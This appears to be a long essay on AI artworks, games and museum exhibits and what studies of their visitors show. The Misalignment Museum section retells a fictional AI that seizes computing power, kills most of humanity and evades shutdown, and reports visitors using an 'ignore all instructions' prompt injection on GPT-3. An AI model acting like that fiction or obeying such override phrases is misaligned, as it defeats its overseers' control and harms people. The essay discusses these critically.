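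A face detector looked for faces in the uploaded picture and passed any it found to a classifier, a program trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures to sort new ones into the same categories. The website returned the picture with a box around the face and the classifier's label. If there was no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene. According to the project's page, *ImageNet Roulette*, the makers removed proper nouns and any category with fewer than 100 pictures, leaving about 2,500 labels.

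A classifier like this always outputs one of its labels. As an invented example, suppose it had only four and gave a woman's photograph 28% for "nonsmoker", 26% for "grinner", 24% for "convict" and 22% for "psycholinguist". The website would show her "nonsmoker". She wouldn't learn that "convict" had scored almost as high, or that there was hardly any basis for choosing one label over another. None of the labels could indicate that a photograph doesn't show whether someone smokes.

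The machine called strangers convicts, though nobody had decided that it should, because its labels came from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. ImageNet's makers took WordNet's nouns, looked them up in image search engines and paid online workers to check the results. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a paper by ImageNet's own team, each worker saw one term, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed the term. This works well for "Burmese cat", but for "failure", another of the categories, workers had to judge from strangers' photos who was a failure.

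The search engines also added distortions, because they then found pictures mostly by caption or tag. The pictures for "Bahamian" mainly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

Many of the labels users got were merely silly. In *Everyday people*, Johnson (2019) was labelled a draughtsman and Donald Trump Jr. a flight attendant. But Johnson also noticed that, in the results people shared, those who looked white generally got jobs or other roles, while those with darker skin often got words for race. Fortune's *ImageNet Roulette highlights bias in A.I* (2019) reports that some users with darker skin got "wrongdoer, offender" or "convict". Captions may explain part of the pattern, since someone who posts a photograph of a white surgeon will probably caption it "surgeon" rather than "white surgeon".

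*Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) reproduces a post by a Black user who got only racial labels whatever picture he uploaded. He pointed out that "Doctor" and "Parent" were also possible. Repeating the test and comparing the results with other possible labels suggests that he understood more about the model than someone who was just surprised by a single label. But people are more likely to post a shocking label than "grinner", so we can't tell from the posts how often the website insulted its users.

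Users may also not have known whose model they were trying. Ruiz refers to "the artificial intelligence used by ImageNet", but ImageNet is a collection of pictures, and the artists had made the classifier. A user could easily have concluded that an airport camera would label her the same way.

### Who got the pictures removed

On 17 September 2019, while the website was spreading, ImageNet's team announced that it would remove 600,040 pictures of people and keep 577,244. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), a study of how ordinary users expose harmful algorithms, treats the removal as a result of the artwork. In their announcement, however, Yang and colleagues state that they alone "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the work, and the dates support them on the main point. They don't mention the artists.

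| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | ImageNet's team starts a project on fairness in the person categories |
| January 2019 | The team disables downloads of the full dataset |
| March 2019 | ImageNet Roulette opens as a physical exhibit |
| August 2019 | The team submits its paper for peer review |
| 12 September 2019 | Crawford and Paglen's exhibition *Training Humans* opens in Milan |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces the removal |
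| 27 September 2019 | The artists take the website offline |

The website went viral in September, when the team's project was already a year old, so it can't have prompted the project. It may have affected the timing of the team's summary, which came out while the paper was still under review. Crawford and Paglen's essay also thanks Olga Russakovsky, a member of ImageNet's team, among the people who had helped with feedback, research or conversation over the years, so either group may have influenced the other before any of this became public.

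Twelve graduate students reviewed the 2,832 person categories to decide what to remove, and flagged 1,593 as offensive or likely to offend in the wrong context. The team also asked online workers how easily they could picture each remaining label, because a harmless word such as "philanthropist" may not describe anything visible. Only 158 categories passed both tests. The ImageNet team reported in March 2021 that it had removed about 2,700 person categories from the full dataset (ImageNet, 2021).

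Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan as a first step but doubted that deletion would solve much. People had already downloaded the pictures many times, and deleting the originals would make it harder for researchers to trace what existing systems had learned from them. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) surveyed 65 models trained on versions of the full dataset. Only one of the 20 models that came after the cleaned version's release had used it. They also found 25,593 pictures from the removed categories still in the dataset under other labels. Crawford is not a neutral judge of whether the removal worked, but others can repeat the count.

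### Whether it was a fair test

Johnson reports that Peter Skomoroch, an investor and former LinkedIn data scientist, called ImageNet Roulette "junk science" and a "broken demo". He objected that researchers could study bias in real systems, while the artists had built a bad one for shock value. Barber adds that most researchers used only a smaller set of 1,000 ImageNet categories, three of which were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A model trained on that set alone couldn't label anyone a convict.

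Luccioni and Crawford's survey weakens this objection, because nearly all of the 65 models were trained on versions that still contained the offensive categories. But developers usually replace a model's list of labels when they adapt it to a new task, so the adapted model can't print the old insults. It is hard to tell what effect those insults still have on the model.

Alexander Wong, a computer scientist who has studied ImageNet, was more concerned about the pictures without person labels. He told Barber that people appear in about 15% of these pictures, so a model might learn to associate computers with young white men. Barber thinks such associations are more likely to turn up in widely used models than anything in the person labels. A website demonstrating them would be much less engaging, though, because it wouldn't show a rude word next to the visitor's face.

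ImageNet Roulette therefore gave an accurate picture of what a famous dataset contained, but a much less accurate one of the AI people were using in 2019. It is still an unusually clear example of how a model acquires values, because anyone can trace its insults back to WordNet.

### The faces on the gallery wall

Users of the website chose which pictures to upload, and the makers promised not to store them. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Michael Lyons, a professor of image arts and science at Ritsumeikan University, objects to the Milan exhibition showing people's faces without giving them a choice. He discloses a personal stake, because he helped make one of the sets of photographs on show.

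In 1996 Lyons and two colleagues photographed ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific use of the pictures. Crawford and Paglen exhibited them in Milan, and later at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant, without asking the women. The Fondazione Prada told Lyons that this use counted as non-commercial scientific research. He considers this claim indefensible because the Milan show sold tickets and a catalogue.

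Crawford had said in an interview that anyone who recognised a face could have it removed. Lyons replies that consent has to come first, and what happened next supports him. Visitors' photographs of the faces spread online, and Getty Images put a picture of one of the women on sale. She had never heard of the exhibition, so she could not have asked for her face to be removed, and she was shocked when Lyons told her.

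Crawford and Paglen covered the faces in their essay's examples from ImageNet, but for months the essay's website used the face of one of the Japanese women as its icon, so her picture appeared whenever somebody shared the link. The lapse is worse because the essay criticises ImageNet for using people's pictures without their knowledge.

Lyons also disputes the essay's description of the photographs as a set for teaching machines to recognise emotions. He and his colleagues made them to test a model of how people perceive faces, and other researchers later began using them for training. He develops this complaint in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021). This doesn't excuse ImageNet's labels, some of which Lyons himself calls demeaning. But his ethical objection would stand even if the essay had every fact right, because the artists could have asked the ten women for permission or photographed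 volunteers in the same poses.

### Hiding from a car's camera

*How (not) to get hit by a self-driving car* is a street game by the artist Tomo Kihara and Daniel Coppen of the design duo Playfool. The player tries to cross a mock road in front of a camera without being recognized as a pedestrian. A large screen shows her image beside a percentage, which is the program's confidence that she is a pedestrian, and she loses if it rises above a limit. According to Ars Electronica's festival page about the work, a player who wins might have been killed by a real car with a similar system.

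The game uses the Single Shot Detector (SSD), according to designboom's *this street-based game challenges you to get hit by a self-driving car*, which describes a July 2023 showing in Bristol. SSD finds and labels the objects in a picture in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for video. Researchers published it in 2016, so it was already old when the game opened.

The limit matters as much as the model. Suppose a car's program gave these scores, which are invented:

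| In front of the car | Confidence that it is a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Adult walking | 97% |
| Child on a scooter | 62% |
| Cardboard figure outside a shop | 55% |
| Person crawling under a box | 34% |
| Postbox | 12% |

With a limit of 50%, the car stops for the cardboard figure but hits the person under the box. With a limit of 30%, it stops for both. With a limit of 60%, it ignores the cardboard but still hits the person, and the child's score is only just above the limit. No limit makes the car stop for every person and ignore every object, because the cardboard figure scores higher than the person under the box. Engineers can improve the model, but they also have to decide how many needless stops to accept to avoid one collision. The player doesn't make this decision, because the makers have already set the limit.

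Players' reports are mostly about tactics. A reporter for Kotaku wore one traffic cone as a hat and two on the arms, hopped across with legs together, and lost within seconds. In San Francisco in March 2024, a journalist hid behind a stop sign and the program labelled him "fire", according to Hackaday's *Art exhibit lets you hide from self driving cars* (2024). Players guess what the program responds to, such as the outline of two legs, and find out at once if they are wrong. It is harder to tell what they then believe about real cars, though the makers explain that cars with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, are much harder to fool.

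Missing a player who imitates a crab is less worrying than missing a child in a raincoat. Ars Electronica's page says the system might miss small children and wheelchair users, but a player who wins by crawling learns little about how well it detects them. If everyone first walked or wheeled across normally and compared their percentages, they would see whom the program recognises least well without a disguise.

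Winners decide whether the makers may use anonymised footage of them to improve the AI or must delete it. This is a good question for players who have just enjoyed going undetected, because sharing the footage might make cars safer but would also make those players easier for cameras to detect. The footage may be less useful as training data, though, because it presumably shows many people behaving in ways that few pedestrians would.

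### Drawing what a machine can't recognise

Kihara and Playfool, the duo of Coppen and Saki Maruyama, used a similar idea in Deviation Game. It began as an installation in Tokyo in 2022 and came out for home computers on 12 December 2025, according to Deviation Game's *Press Kit*. On 24 December it opened in the permanent exhibition at Miraikan, Japan's national museum of emerging science, according to Miraikan's *Exploring Human Creativity That AI Lacks* (2025).

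One player draws a secret word, such as "flamingo", while the other players and an image-recognition model try to guess it. The people lose if the model guesses the word. They win only if they guess it and the model doesn't, so drawing an unrecognisable flamingo doesn't help.

An earlier *Deviation Game Press Kit* names Google's Gemini as the model. The Steam shop page for the home version of *Deviation Game* says the makers are trying various models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many of them. It is unclear which model visitors to Miraikan play against. The model doesn't learn during play, though the makers may later retrain it on drawings from players who consent.

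The *Deviation Game* website describes the AI as a "discriminator" that determines whether an expression has existed before, and says that people have to produce something outside its training data to win. This may inspire players, but a win is poor evidence of originality. One sister might draw a burnt pan for "birthday", and the other might guess it because their father once ruined the cake. The model would fail because it has no information about their father, and so would a stranger. Adding a stranger to the guessers would help distinguish a private joke from a drawing that people in general can read and the model can't. An original drawing could also lose, because models are trained largely so that they can recognise drawings unlike any they have seen.

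The score also depends on the rules. The model gets several guesses, and it gets more when there are more players. Suppose its first guess is right for 40% of drawings, and one of its first five is right for 75%. A larger group would then lose far more often to the same model.

The makers believe players learn to express themselves in new ways. The game's 79 Steam reviews are rated "very positive" overall, but that is evidence of enjoyment rather than learning. A player who could explain why her second flamingo fooled the model when her first hadn't would have learned something about how the model works. There seems to be no study that asks players for such an explanation.

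### A machine with opinions about people's looks

ImageNet Roulette could only pick a label from a list, but "AI & Me", by the Romanian duo mots (Daniela Nedovescu and Octavian Mot), uses newer models that can write text. A visitor sits in front of a machine called The Confessional, which uses only her camera image to answer 30 to 40 questions about her, such as how old she is, whether she is going bald and whether she is a criminal. A more capable model then uses these answers and her image to write a blunt opinion of her. If the opinion is favourable enough, nearby screens show her in invented scenes or next to AI-generated siblings.

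Nedovescu and Mot report in *What we learned from making "AI & Me"* that more than 2,000 people tried the machine at two art festivals and a private event in Germany. The artists had worried that people would refuse because of privacy, so they printed a summary of what happened to the pictures. Most visitors didn't read it or care. They queued and took photographs of their friends in front of the machine. Some sat down again with a different hairstyle, no glasses or fewer clothes, hoping for a kinder answer, but they usually got another rude one.

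Two participants gave the artists a fuller account. The machine told one woman that she had a sad face and that darkness was coming out of her. She laughed at first, then felt sick because it seemed to have invaded her personal space. The other, a man, felt it had seen only the bad parts of his body.

Nedovescu and Mot draw broad conclusions from this, including a "universal truth" that everyone is a bit narcissistic. But people who hate the idea of a machine judging their looks presumably didn't take part. The observation about privacy is more convincing because it concerns what visitors did and contradicted the artists' expectations.

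The artists also call the machine honest, which is misleading because they designed it to be blunt and kept adjusting its tone during the shows. If they had asked for compliments, the same model would probably have written something nice about the same faces. Visitors who took off their glasses were running a sensible experiment, but a model like this may describe the same picture differently each time. They would have had to sit down twice without changing anything before they could attribute a different description to the glasses. Other researchers can't easily repeat the test because the artists don't name the models.

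### When the model changes

A work that relies on a trained model can go out of date in months, whereas Universal Paperclips still follows the rules Lantz wrote in 2017. The first Deviation Game came out before Gemini existed. Gemini appears in a press kit from about the end of 2024, and a year later the makers were switching between models. The game's Steam page includes a warning that the technology is "fairly volatile" and that the game's price may rise if its suppliers charge more.

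Each new model can change what players learn. Suppose the makers had permission to keep 100 drawings that fooled the old model, and the new one recognised 70 of them. Many players' theories about what a machine can't see would be wrong. The makers could run this test whenever they switch models and put the results on the wall to show visitors how quickly such limits change. They might also have to change the rules, because few people enjoy a game they can't win.

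A work that keeps its old model becomes a historical exhibit. ImageNet Roulette, which now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries (Paglen, *ImageNet Roulette*), gives visitors labels that ImageNet has since withdrawn. This is fine if the wall text says the model dates from 2019. Otherwise, visitors may think its insulting labels reflect the current state of AI.

Artists can preserve a model only if they have their own copy, because a company that rents one out can change or retire it. Public contests where people try to talk a chatbot out of its instructions also become outdated, since what works on one version may fail on the next.

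The makers of Deviation Game plan to let players choose which model to play against. This may be the best solution, because if a drawing fools one model but not another, players can see that the failure is specific to that model. Researchers who question visitors should also record the model's name and version, because the correct answer to "Can this program recognise a person who is crawling?" may change from no to yes within six months.

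## AI exhibitions and the studies of their visitors

The Misalignment Museum, which opened in San Francisco in March 2023, is the exhibition most directly about alignment. It attracted many reporters, but no one appears to have studied what its visitors understood. Researchers have studied visitors at other exhibitions, mostly ones about how AI works or AI in art. Their findings depend a good deal on whether they watched and interviewed visitors or gave them the same questionnaire twice.

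### An apology from the machine

In the museum's fiction, according to Mission Local, an AI seized most of the world to get more computing power and killed almost everyone. It then realised its mistake and created the museum as a memorial. Passers-by could read the caption "Sorry for killing most of humanity" from the street.

The first half of this story fits Omohundro's idea of basic drives, which include gathering resources. In the museum's original storyboard, from 2022, people try to turn the computers off, which brings down most of the world's infrastructure but leaves the AI running in places that are hard to reach. This is a sensible point about oversight, because an off switch is much less useful once people depend on what it turns off.

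The apology is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the storyboard, the AI becomes so clever that it starts to see why killing people was unethical. The orthogonality thesis allows for a clever machine that cares about ethics, but it also allows for one that understands every objection to killing and keeps killing anyway. A visitor who took the story literally might conclude that a dangerous AI would start to care about ethics if it got clever enough, which is nearly the opposite of what many alignment researchers fear. The plot depends on the AI's remorse, which is its reason for opening the museum.

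### Three exhibits about misalignment

Paperclip Embrace is a sculpture of two people hugging, built from about 15,000 paperclips. It refers to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips, and NBC New York reports that the artists also gave the figures extra fingers because image generators often mangled hands. The sculpture shows the end of the thought experiment, people turned into paperclips, but not the reasoning that leads there. Viewers who know the story may find it sad, since the machine would have no use for the embrace, only for the people's atoms, but others will see only two people made of paperclips. The game Universal Paperclips better explains how a machine could reach that end, though it takes hours to play and the sculpture can be viewed in a minute.

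Elsewhere in the museum, two Roomba robot vacuums shuffled around with brooms attached, a reference to the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which enchanted brooms won't stop working. The joke is mainly about oversight, since the brooms have the right task but nobody can call them off. A real Roomba differs in a fairly important way because it has an off button. The piece is probably the easiest exhibit to understand, at least for anyone who has seen the film.

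At the Church of GPT, visitors knelt at an altar with two electric candles and talked to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which answered in a synthetic voice. The artists had it play an AI that people worship in a dystopian future. When a reporter from NBC New York asked what to call it, it replied that any name would do but its power was "not to be taken lightly".

The model was playing the role the artists had given it, so its misaligned-sounding reply is not evidence of what GPT-3 would have done without that role. Seconds later, two people behind the reporter tried prompt injection, asking the model to forget its original instructions, but it failed. It presumably worked for some people, because a visitor's note dated 15 April, Niche Museums' *Misalignment Museum* (2023), recommends telling the machine to ignore all instructions and talk like a pirate. These visitors had found a real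 alignment question, which is whether a machine should obey the people who set it up or the person kneeling in front of it.

Other exhibits had less to do with misalignment. Little robots in Spam tins typed text from a model trained on Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and a piano played music generated from the activity of bacteria. A bathtub full of pasta was a reference to a 2021 blog post about a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. NBC New York's reporter thought such references could baffle outsiders, but noted that other people there got the joke.

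### Who paid and who came

The curator, Audrey Kim, had become interested in AI safety while working at Cruise, a self-driving car company. She put the show together in four months with money from an anonymous donor. All 100 tickets for the opening sold within two days. A venture firm, Factorial Funds, committed $250,000 toward the $2.5 million Kim hoped to raise by 1 May for a larger, permanent home.

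The first run ended in May. In August, Chase Center's *Thrive City Announces Misalignment Museum Grand Opening* (2023) announced the museum's move to the district around San Francisco's basketball arena, after a fundraiser there with a DJ set by the musician Grimes and AI-generated cocktails. Funcheap's *SF’s AI-Themed “Misalignment Museum” Opening at Thrive City (Sept. 21-Nov. 19)* lists a free run of about two months. A later notice from the museum describes it as temporarily closed and "reopening in 2025", and the organisers were still looking for founding donors for a permanent exhibit. It is unclear whether they found any.

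The record of visitors' reactions consists of press interviews and a few remarks by people who went. At the opening, one tech worker told Mission Local that he was all right for now and added, "Ask me in five years." Another suggested, half joking, that humans were just an incubator for AI. A third, who had a master's degree in computer engineering, thought that worrying was reasonable but difficult because the danger seemed so far away. They may well have held these opinions when they arrived, and the article doesn't report whether the exhibits changed their minds.

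The opening was also about a mile from OpenAI's headquarters, so one would expect to find three people there with a background in technology. Chase Center says the museum's visitors came from all over the world and from "various tech and non-tech backgrounds", but it was promoting a new attraction and gives no numbers.

Kim told NBC New York that she wanted to give people room to reflect, not dictate an opinion. She also said that nobody can think critically about a technology without some basic knowledge of it. The museum could have checked whether visitors had that knowledge by asking them, on a card at the exit, why the AI in the story wanted more computers. A visitor who wrote "because it was evil" would have missed something the exhibition was meant to explain.

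### What artists expect audiences to learn

Kim's remarks describe a curator's hopes, and some research on AI art also lacks evidence from visitors. In *AI in the Public Eye*, Hemment, Currie and colleagues (2023) explored how art might help the public understand AI, but they didn't question any visitors. They held three online workshops in July and August 2020, where three of the co-authors, the artists Jake Elwes, Anna Ridler and Caroline Sinders, talked with engineers, social scientists and philosophers. They note that few researchers have systematically studied how audiences receive AI art.

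Hemment and colleagues distinguish four kinds of public AI literacy: knowing that a product uses AI, understanding how the technology works, judging what people should use it for, and seeing how AI relates to power in society. They want art to concentrate on the last. To understand alignment, though, a visitor has to grasp how a system can pursue the wrong goal and think about what the right goal would be.

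Ridler photographed tulips, labelled thousands of the pictures by hand, and exhibited them to show the human work behind a dataset. She also balanced her data carefully, but the model still didn't produce a representative range of pictures. This finding is useful for understanding value formation, because visitors to a work about biased data may easily leave thinking that better data would solve the problem, when sometimes it doesn't.

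The workshop participants disagreed about what audiences need. A philosopher of AI ethics warned against concentrating on biased datasets, because removing the bias from a facial recognition system might only make the over-policing of minorities more effective. One social scientist told the artists that demystifying AI wasn't their responsibility. Another questioned the idea that people dislike science because they don't understand it, and someone else remarked that people happily board planes without understanding them. Elwes thought a purely explanatory work would fail to engage 99 per cent of its audience.

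Several of these are claims about the public that a researcher could test by asking visitors. Hemment and colleagues conclude that creative methods effectively illuminate technical and social issues. They may be right, but the workshops show only how these artists intend their work to do this.

### Families who tried to trick a machine

Over three days at a science centre on the US West Coast, Greenwald and colleagues followed seven family groups through the Virtually Human Experience, an exhibit mainly for children aged 7 to 12. In its activities, visitors consider how a person does something, such as recognising a happy face, and then how an AI does it.

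One activity, Teach Me Silly, accidentally became a good lesson in alignment. A child makes silly faces for the camera and then serious ones, and the machine learns from these pictures to classify new faces. As the machine takes the pictures, the silly ones appear on the left of the screen and the serious ones on the right. Children like looking at pictures of themselves, so they tend to hold their heads differently for the two kinds of face. Greenwald and colleagues found that the model sometimes learned head position as well as, or instead of, expression.

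Suppose a girl trains the machine on five silly faces, all turned left, and five serious faces, all turned right. The rule she has in mind, "silly means a funny mouth", fits all ten pictures, but so does "silly means turned left". If she then pulls a silly face while looking right, a machine that learned the second rule will label the face serious. Head position is a proxy for expression here, and she finds that out only when she changes one without the other.

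Some children went looking for such cases themselves. One boy seemed to realise that the machine only sorts pictures into two groups and that "silly" and "serious" are just their names. He tried serious faces with and without glasses, and the machine learned the difference quite well. Eight-year-old identical twins came back for a second visit to trick it. They first tried to train it to label one twin "silly" and the other "serious", but it couldn't tell them apart. Then they trained it on expressions and swapped places partway through, and it still seemed to work. The swap changed the person but kept the expressions the same, which is how a careful researcher would test what the machine depends on.

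At another activity, Mirror Mirror, the boy and his sister also held photographs of other children up to the camera and were delighted when the machine recognised the expressions. The photographs came from the machine's training data, so this was about the easiest test the children could have chosen, though they may not have known that.

The observations are good evidence that families can investigate a model unprompted, but weaker evidence that children usually learn from it. The researchers had developed the exhibit themselves, and their paper describes in detail only three of the seven groups, which they chose as particularly illustrative. Some visitors got frustrated when the machine responded to head position. Greenwald and colleagues report that museum staff, and often parents, were instrumental in turning confusion into discovery. A child without that help might have left believing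 that the machine was broken.

### Two exhibitions in Seoul

At the Korean university KAIST, a team under the design professor Sangsu Lee worked with artists and AI developers to create AI with Weird Wonderland, an art exhibition for young people. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Fostering Youth's Critical Thinking Competency about AI through Exhibition* (2024) describes its four exhibits. One was meant to make visitors realise that cameras can record their faces and movements without their knowledge, and another to make them imagine a future in which even the way they walk becomes surveillance data. A third was about an AI's life after its user's death.

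The exhibit closest to alignment, "AI Recommendation: Comfort or Losing Control?", was about people who rely on an AI's useful suggestions and may lose the ability to decide for themselves. This is an unusual oversight problem because it comes from users losing the habit of correcting the AI, not from the AI resisting correction.

The team invited young people to the exhibition and presented the study in 2023 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. According to KAIST Breakthroughs, the exhibition helped the participants connect AI with their own lives through critical thinking. This is plausible, but the university's summary omits how many people took part, what the researchers asked and how they recognised critical thinking. The outcome is also modest, since a teenager could connect AI with her life by realising that her video app recommends things, which she may already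 have known.

*Diffusion TV* (2026) describes an installation about how diffusion models generate images, shown at the Hangaram Design Museum in Seoul in May 2025. These models start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The installation presents this as tuning an old television, and visitors use the aerial to clear the noise. The paper's account of visitors comes from its author's observations and video recordings, and it states that this was not a structured study.

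Visitors generally seemed to find the aerial intuitive. Older people knew how to use such a television, while some younger ones struggled. Some visitors didn't go through all the content or expected the television to do more than it did. The author concludes that the tuning helped people experience how the pictures are made and interpret the work without instruction. But an observer can't see this, since a visitor who enjoys clearing up a fuzzy picture looks the same as one who has understood how the model works. The comparison could also mislead, because an old television recovers a picture that somebody has broadcast, whereas a diffusion model starts from noise and produces a new one.

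### Before and after a light festival

In *Illuminating Perspectives*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Remie (2024) asked people the same questions before and after a visit to the Amsterdam Light Festival. The festival ran from 30 November 2023 to 21 January 2024 and showed more than twenty light artworks around the city centre on the theme of AI and technology.

Ticket buyers could fill in an online questionnaire before their visit and another afterwards. The questionnaires were long, at 33 and 38 questions, but people who finished could win one of 25 vouchers worth €20. Of the 782 people who started, 168 (21%) completed both parts. About 86% of these had a university degree and 74% were women. Before the visit, their acceptance of AI was around 4.4 out of 7, much the same as in the larger group that answered the first questionnaire. This gives some reassurance that those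 who dropped out had similar views at the start, but it doesn't show whether the festival affected them in the same way.

The attitude questions concerned AI in general, not AI art. Four of them, from an existing scale, measured fear and acceptance from 1 to 7:

| | Before the visit | After the visit | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear of AI** | 3.73 | 3.64 | 0.28 |
| **Acceptance of AI** | 4.43 | 4.38 | 0.44 |

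Both averages fell slightly, and chance could easily explain either change. The figures limit how large the festival's average effect could have been, though they don't rule out an effect. Converted into points on the scale, Remie's 95% confidence interval for fear (the range of average changes that fit the data reasonably well) runs from a fall of about a quarter of a point to a rise of less than a tenth.

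A study of this size would very probably have detected a drop in fear if a quarter of the visitors had each become one full point less afraid and nobody had become more afraid, but it would probably have missed the drop if only one visitor in twenty had changed that much.

Remie asked participants to choose up to two emotions from a wheel to describe how they felt about AI, and up to two for AI in art. Before the visit, 70 of the 168 chose only pleasant, energetic emotions for AI in art, and afterwards 57 did. For AI in general, the number rose from 42 to 55. Neither overall pattern of change was statistically significant, though the one for AI in general came close (p = 0.052, against 0.43 for art). That nearly significant result deserves little weight, because the answers are spread over a dozen categories, some with only one or two people.

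Remie had expected the festival to make people more positive about AI, on the theory that people come to like what they encounter often. But many of the artworks dealt with loneliness, lost privacy and loss of control. If they succeeded as art, they might leave visitors more worried about AI, which would count against the hypothesis. Remie suggests that these gloomy subjects may explain the result. The study also had no comparison group, so news about AI that winter could have cancelled out an effect of the festival.

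People who were more familiar with AI feared it less and accepted it more, both before and after. Remie suggests more education as a way to raise acceptance. Familiarity may have reassured these people, but people who like AI also use it more. A higher acceptance score also doesn't necessarily show understanding, because someone who learns how a machine can pursue a proxy for its intended goal may reasonably become more cautious.

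### Comparing the studies

None of these exhibitions was mainly about alignment. Teach Me Silly comes closest, because of a fault in its design. The KAIST exhibit on recommendations and some of the Amsterdam artworks touch on people losing control.

| Study | Main subject | Method | People | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemment and colleagues | AI art, bias and power | Online workshops | Three artists and a group of academics | Artists' aims and strategies | No evidence from visitors |
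| Greenwald and colleagues | AI literacy | Observation and interviews during a second walk through the exhibit | Seven family groups | What families did and how they explained it | Children experimented, often with adult help |
| KAIST Breakthroughs | AI literacy and surveillance | Visits by invited young people | Number not stated | Critical thinking | Young people connected AI with their lives |
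| *Diffusion TV* | How image generators work | Author's observation and video | Number not stated | How visitors used the work | Mostly intuitive, though some younger visitors struggled |
| Remie | Attitudes to AI and feelings about AI art | Same questions before and after, no comparison group | 168 | Fear, acceptance and emotions | No significant change |

The researchers who watched or talked to visitors report curiosity, experiments and insight, while the one who used a before-and-after questionnaire, in Amsterdam, found almost no change. Because this is the only questionnaire study here, the difference may be due as much to the Amsterdam setting as to the method, so it doesn't establish that questionnaires miss the effects of art.

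### Why interviews seem to find more

Part of the explanation is that a case study is unlikely to produce a negative result. A researcher who follows seven families for an hour will almost certainly see one of them do something clever, and will naturally report it. Nobody decides beforehand how few clever acts would count as a negative result. Remie, by contrast, had a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, and reported finding no support for it.

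An average can also hide real changes. If 42 of the 168 festival visitors became one point more afraid of AI, another 42 became one point less afraid, and 84 stayed the same, the average wouldn't move. An interviewer who met ten of these people would probably find that around five had changed their minds, and might justifiably call the festival thought-provoking.

Remie's figures neither confirm nor rule this out. They imply that individual fear scores typically moved by about a point, some up and some down. But the scale is short, and people don't answer such questions exactly the same way twice. A rough calculation from the scale's published consistency suggests that scores would vary by about that much even if nobody's opinion had changed. A longer questionnaire would help separate real changes from noise, although Remie feared it would make even more people give up.

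The studies also looked for different things. Greenwald and colleagues studied how children work out what a machine responds to, while Remie measured whether adults feared or accepted AI. The twins could have learned a great deal about the machine without changing their answers to any of Remie's attitude questions. The visits were very different too. One family spent about an hour in a room with machines that responded to them and staff who could help, while festival visitors walked or took a boat past outdoor artworks on a winter evening. The families may well have learned more.

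Average attitudes therefore probably didn't change in Amsterdam, at least among people willing to answer 71 questions. The result is little evidence about understanding, which Remie didn't test. The family study's results seem to differ mostly because its researchers chose to look for different things.

Researchers could test this by swapping the two studies' methods. Interviews with twenty festival visitors, including some whose scores hadn't moved, would show whether the questionnaire had missed anything. At the science centre, researchers could tell children about a machine that has learned from pictures of cats on sofas and dogs on grass, and ask what it might say about a cat on grass. Half the families, chosen at random, would answer before they went in, and the other half on the way out. If many more children on the way out said "dog" and could explain why, a simple question would have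 been enough to detect what the interviews found. If both groups did equally well, the children were probably already capable of the clever reasoning that the researchers observed.

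## What games and artworks can show about real AI systems

Even a perfect study of visitors would show what ideas they took from a work, not whether those ideas are true of real AI systems. A player may finish Universal Paperclips convinced that a clever machine will turn on its supervisors. She could be right, but the game isn't evidence for this, because Lantz wrote that outcome into the rules.

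### Four claims about a street game

People can use a game or artwork to support four different claims, and each needs its own evidence. In *How (not) to get hit by a self-driving car*, players try to cross in front of a camera without a program recognising them, and somebody might cite the game for all four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the street game offers |
|---|---|---|
| Players now believe that driverless cars can miss people | Players' answers before and after, ideally with a comparison group | Remarks to reporters, mostly about tactics |
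| A program could miss a person in plain view | One clear case, or a sound argument | Every win is a clear case |
| This program, with this limit, often misses people who crawl | Many recorded attempts by different people | Wins and losses that somebody could count |
| Driverless cars in general often miss people who crawl | Tests of many current cars with all their sensors | Almost nothing, since cars with lidar are harder to fool |

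One win is enough to show that a program can miss a person, but a series of losses is much weaker evidence that it can't. A program that missed one crawling player in seven would still have about a 5% chance of recognising twenty in a row.

People can easily collect evidence for one claim and then announce a different one. For example, ImageNet Roulette's insulting labels were good evidence about the artists' own classifier but weak evidence about other classifiers.

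### The argument against fictional evidence

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. He calls this generalising from fictional evidence. He coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence*. He argues in a later essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, that fiction distorts people's thinking even when nobody believes it.

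One problem is that storytellers pick what is fun to watch. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films don't show humankind suddenly dying out without warning, though this may be much likelier than heroes beating an army of robots. Correcting for that bias wouldn't be enough, because a story has to follow a single path, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes or admit that she doesn't know. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

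A film's title then makes hundreds of such decisions look like one possibility. Suppose the future could go in 1,024 equally likely ways. Picking out one of them takes ten bits of evidence, since each bit halves the list. After eight bits, only four futures remain, each with a 25% chance, so most of the evidence is needed just to reach that shortlist. In Yudkowsky's example, it takes 98 of the 100 bits. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has put one elaborate future on the shortlist without any of that evidence.

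People also remember fiction as if it had happened somewhere. They point out that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, even though nobody who had seen the films hid in a shelter on the date of that war. Yudkowsky once made a similar mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to suggest that linking brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that the hardware had never existed.

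His evidence is some conversations and this slip, and he doesn't measure how much a film changes anyone's expectations. But his worry probably applies even more to games, because players remember the events as things they did. A player who spends an afternoon earning the supervisors' trust while playing Universal Paperclips may feel she knows from experience how easily supervisors trust an AI.

### Working out what follows from assumptions

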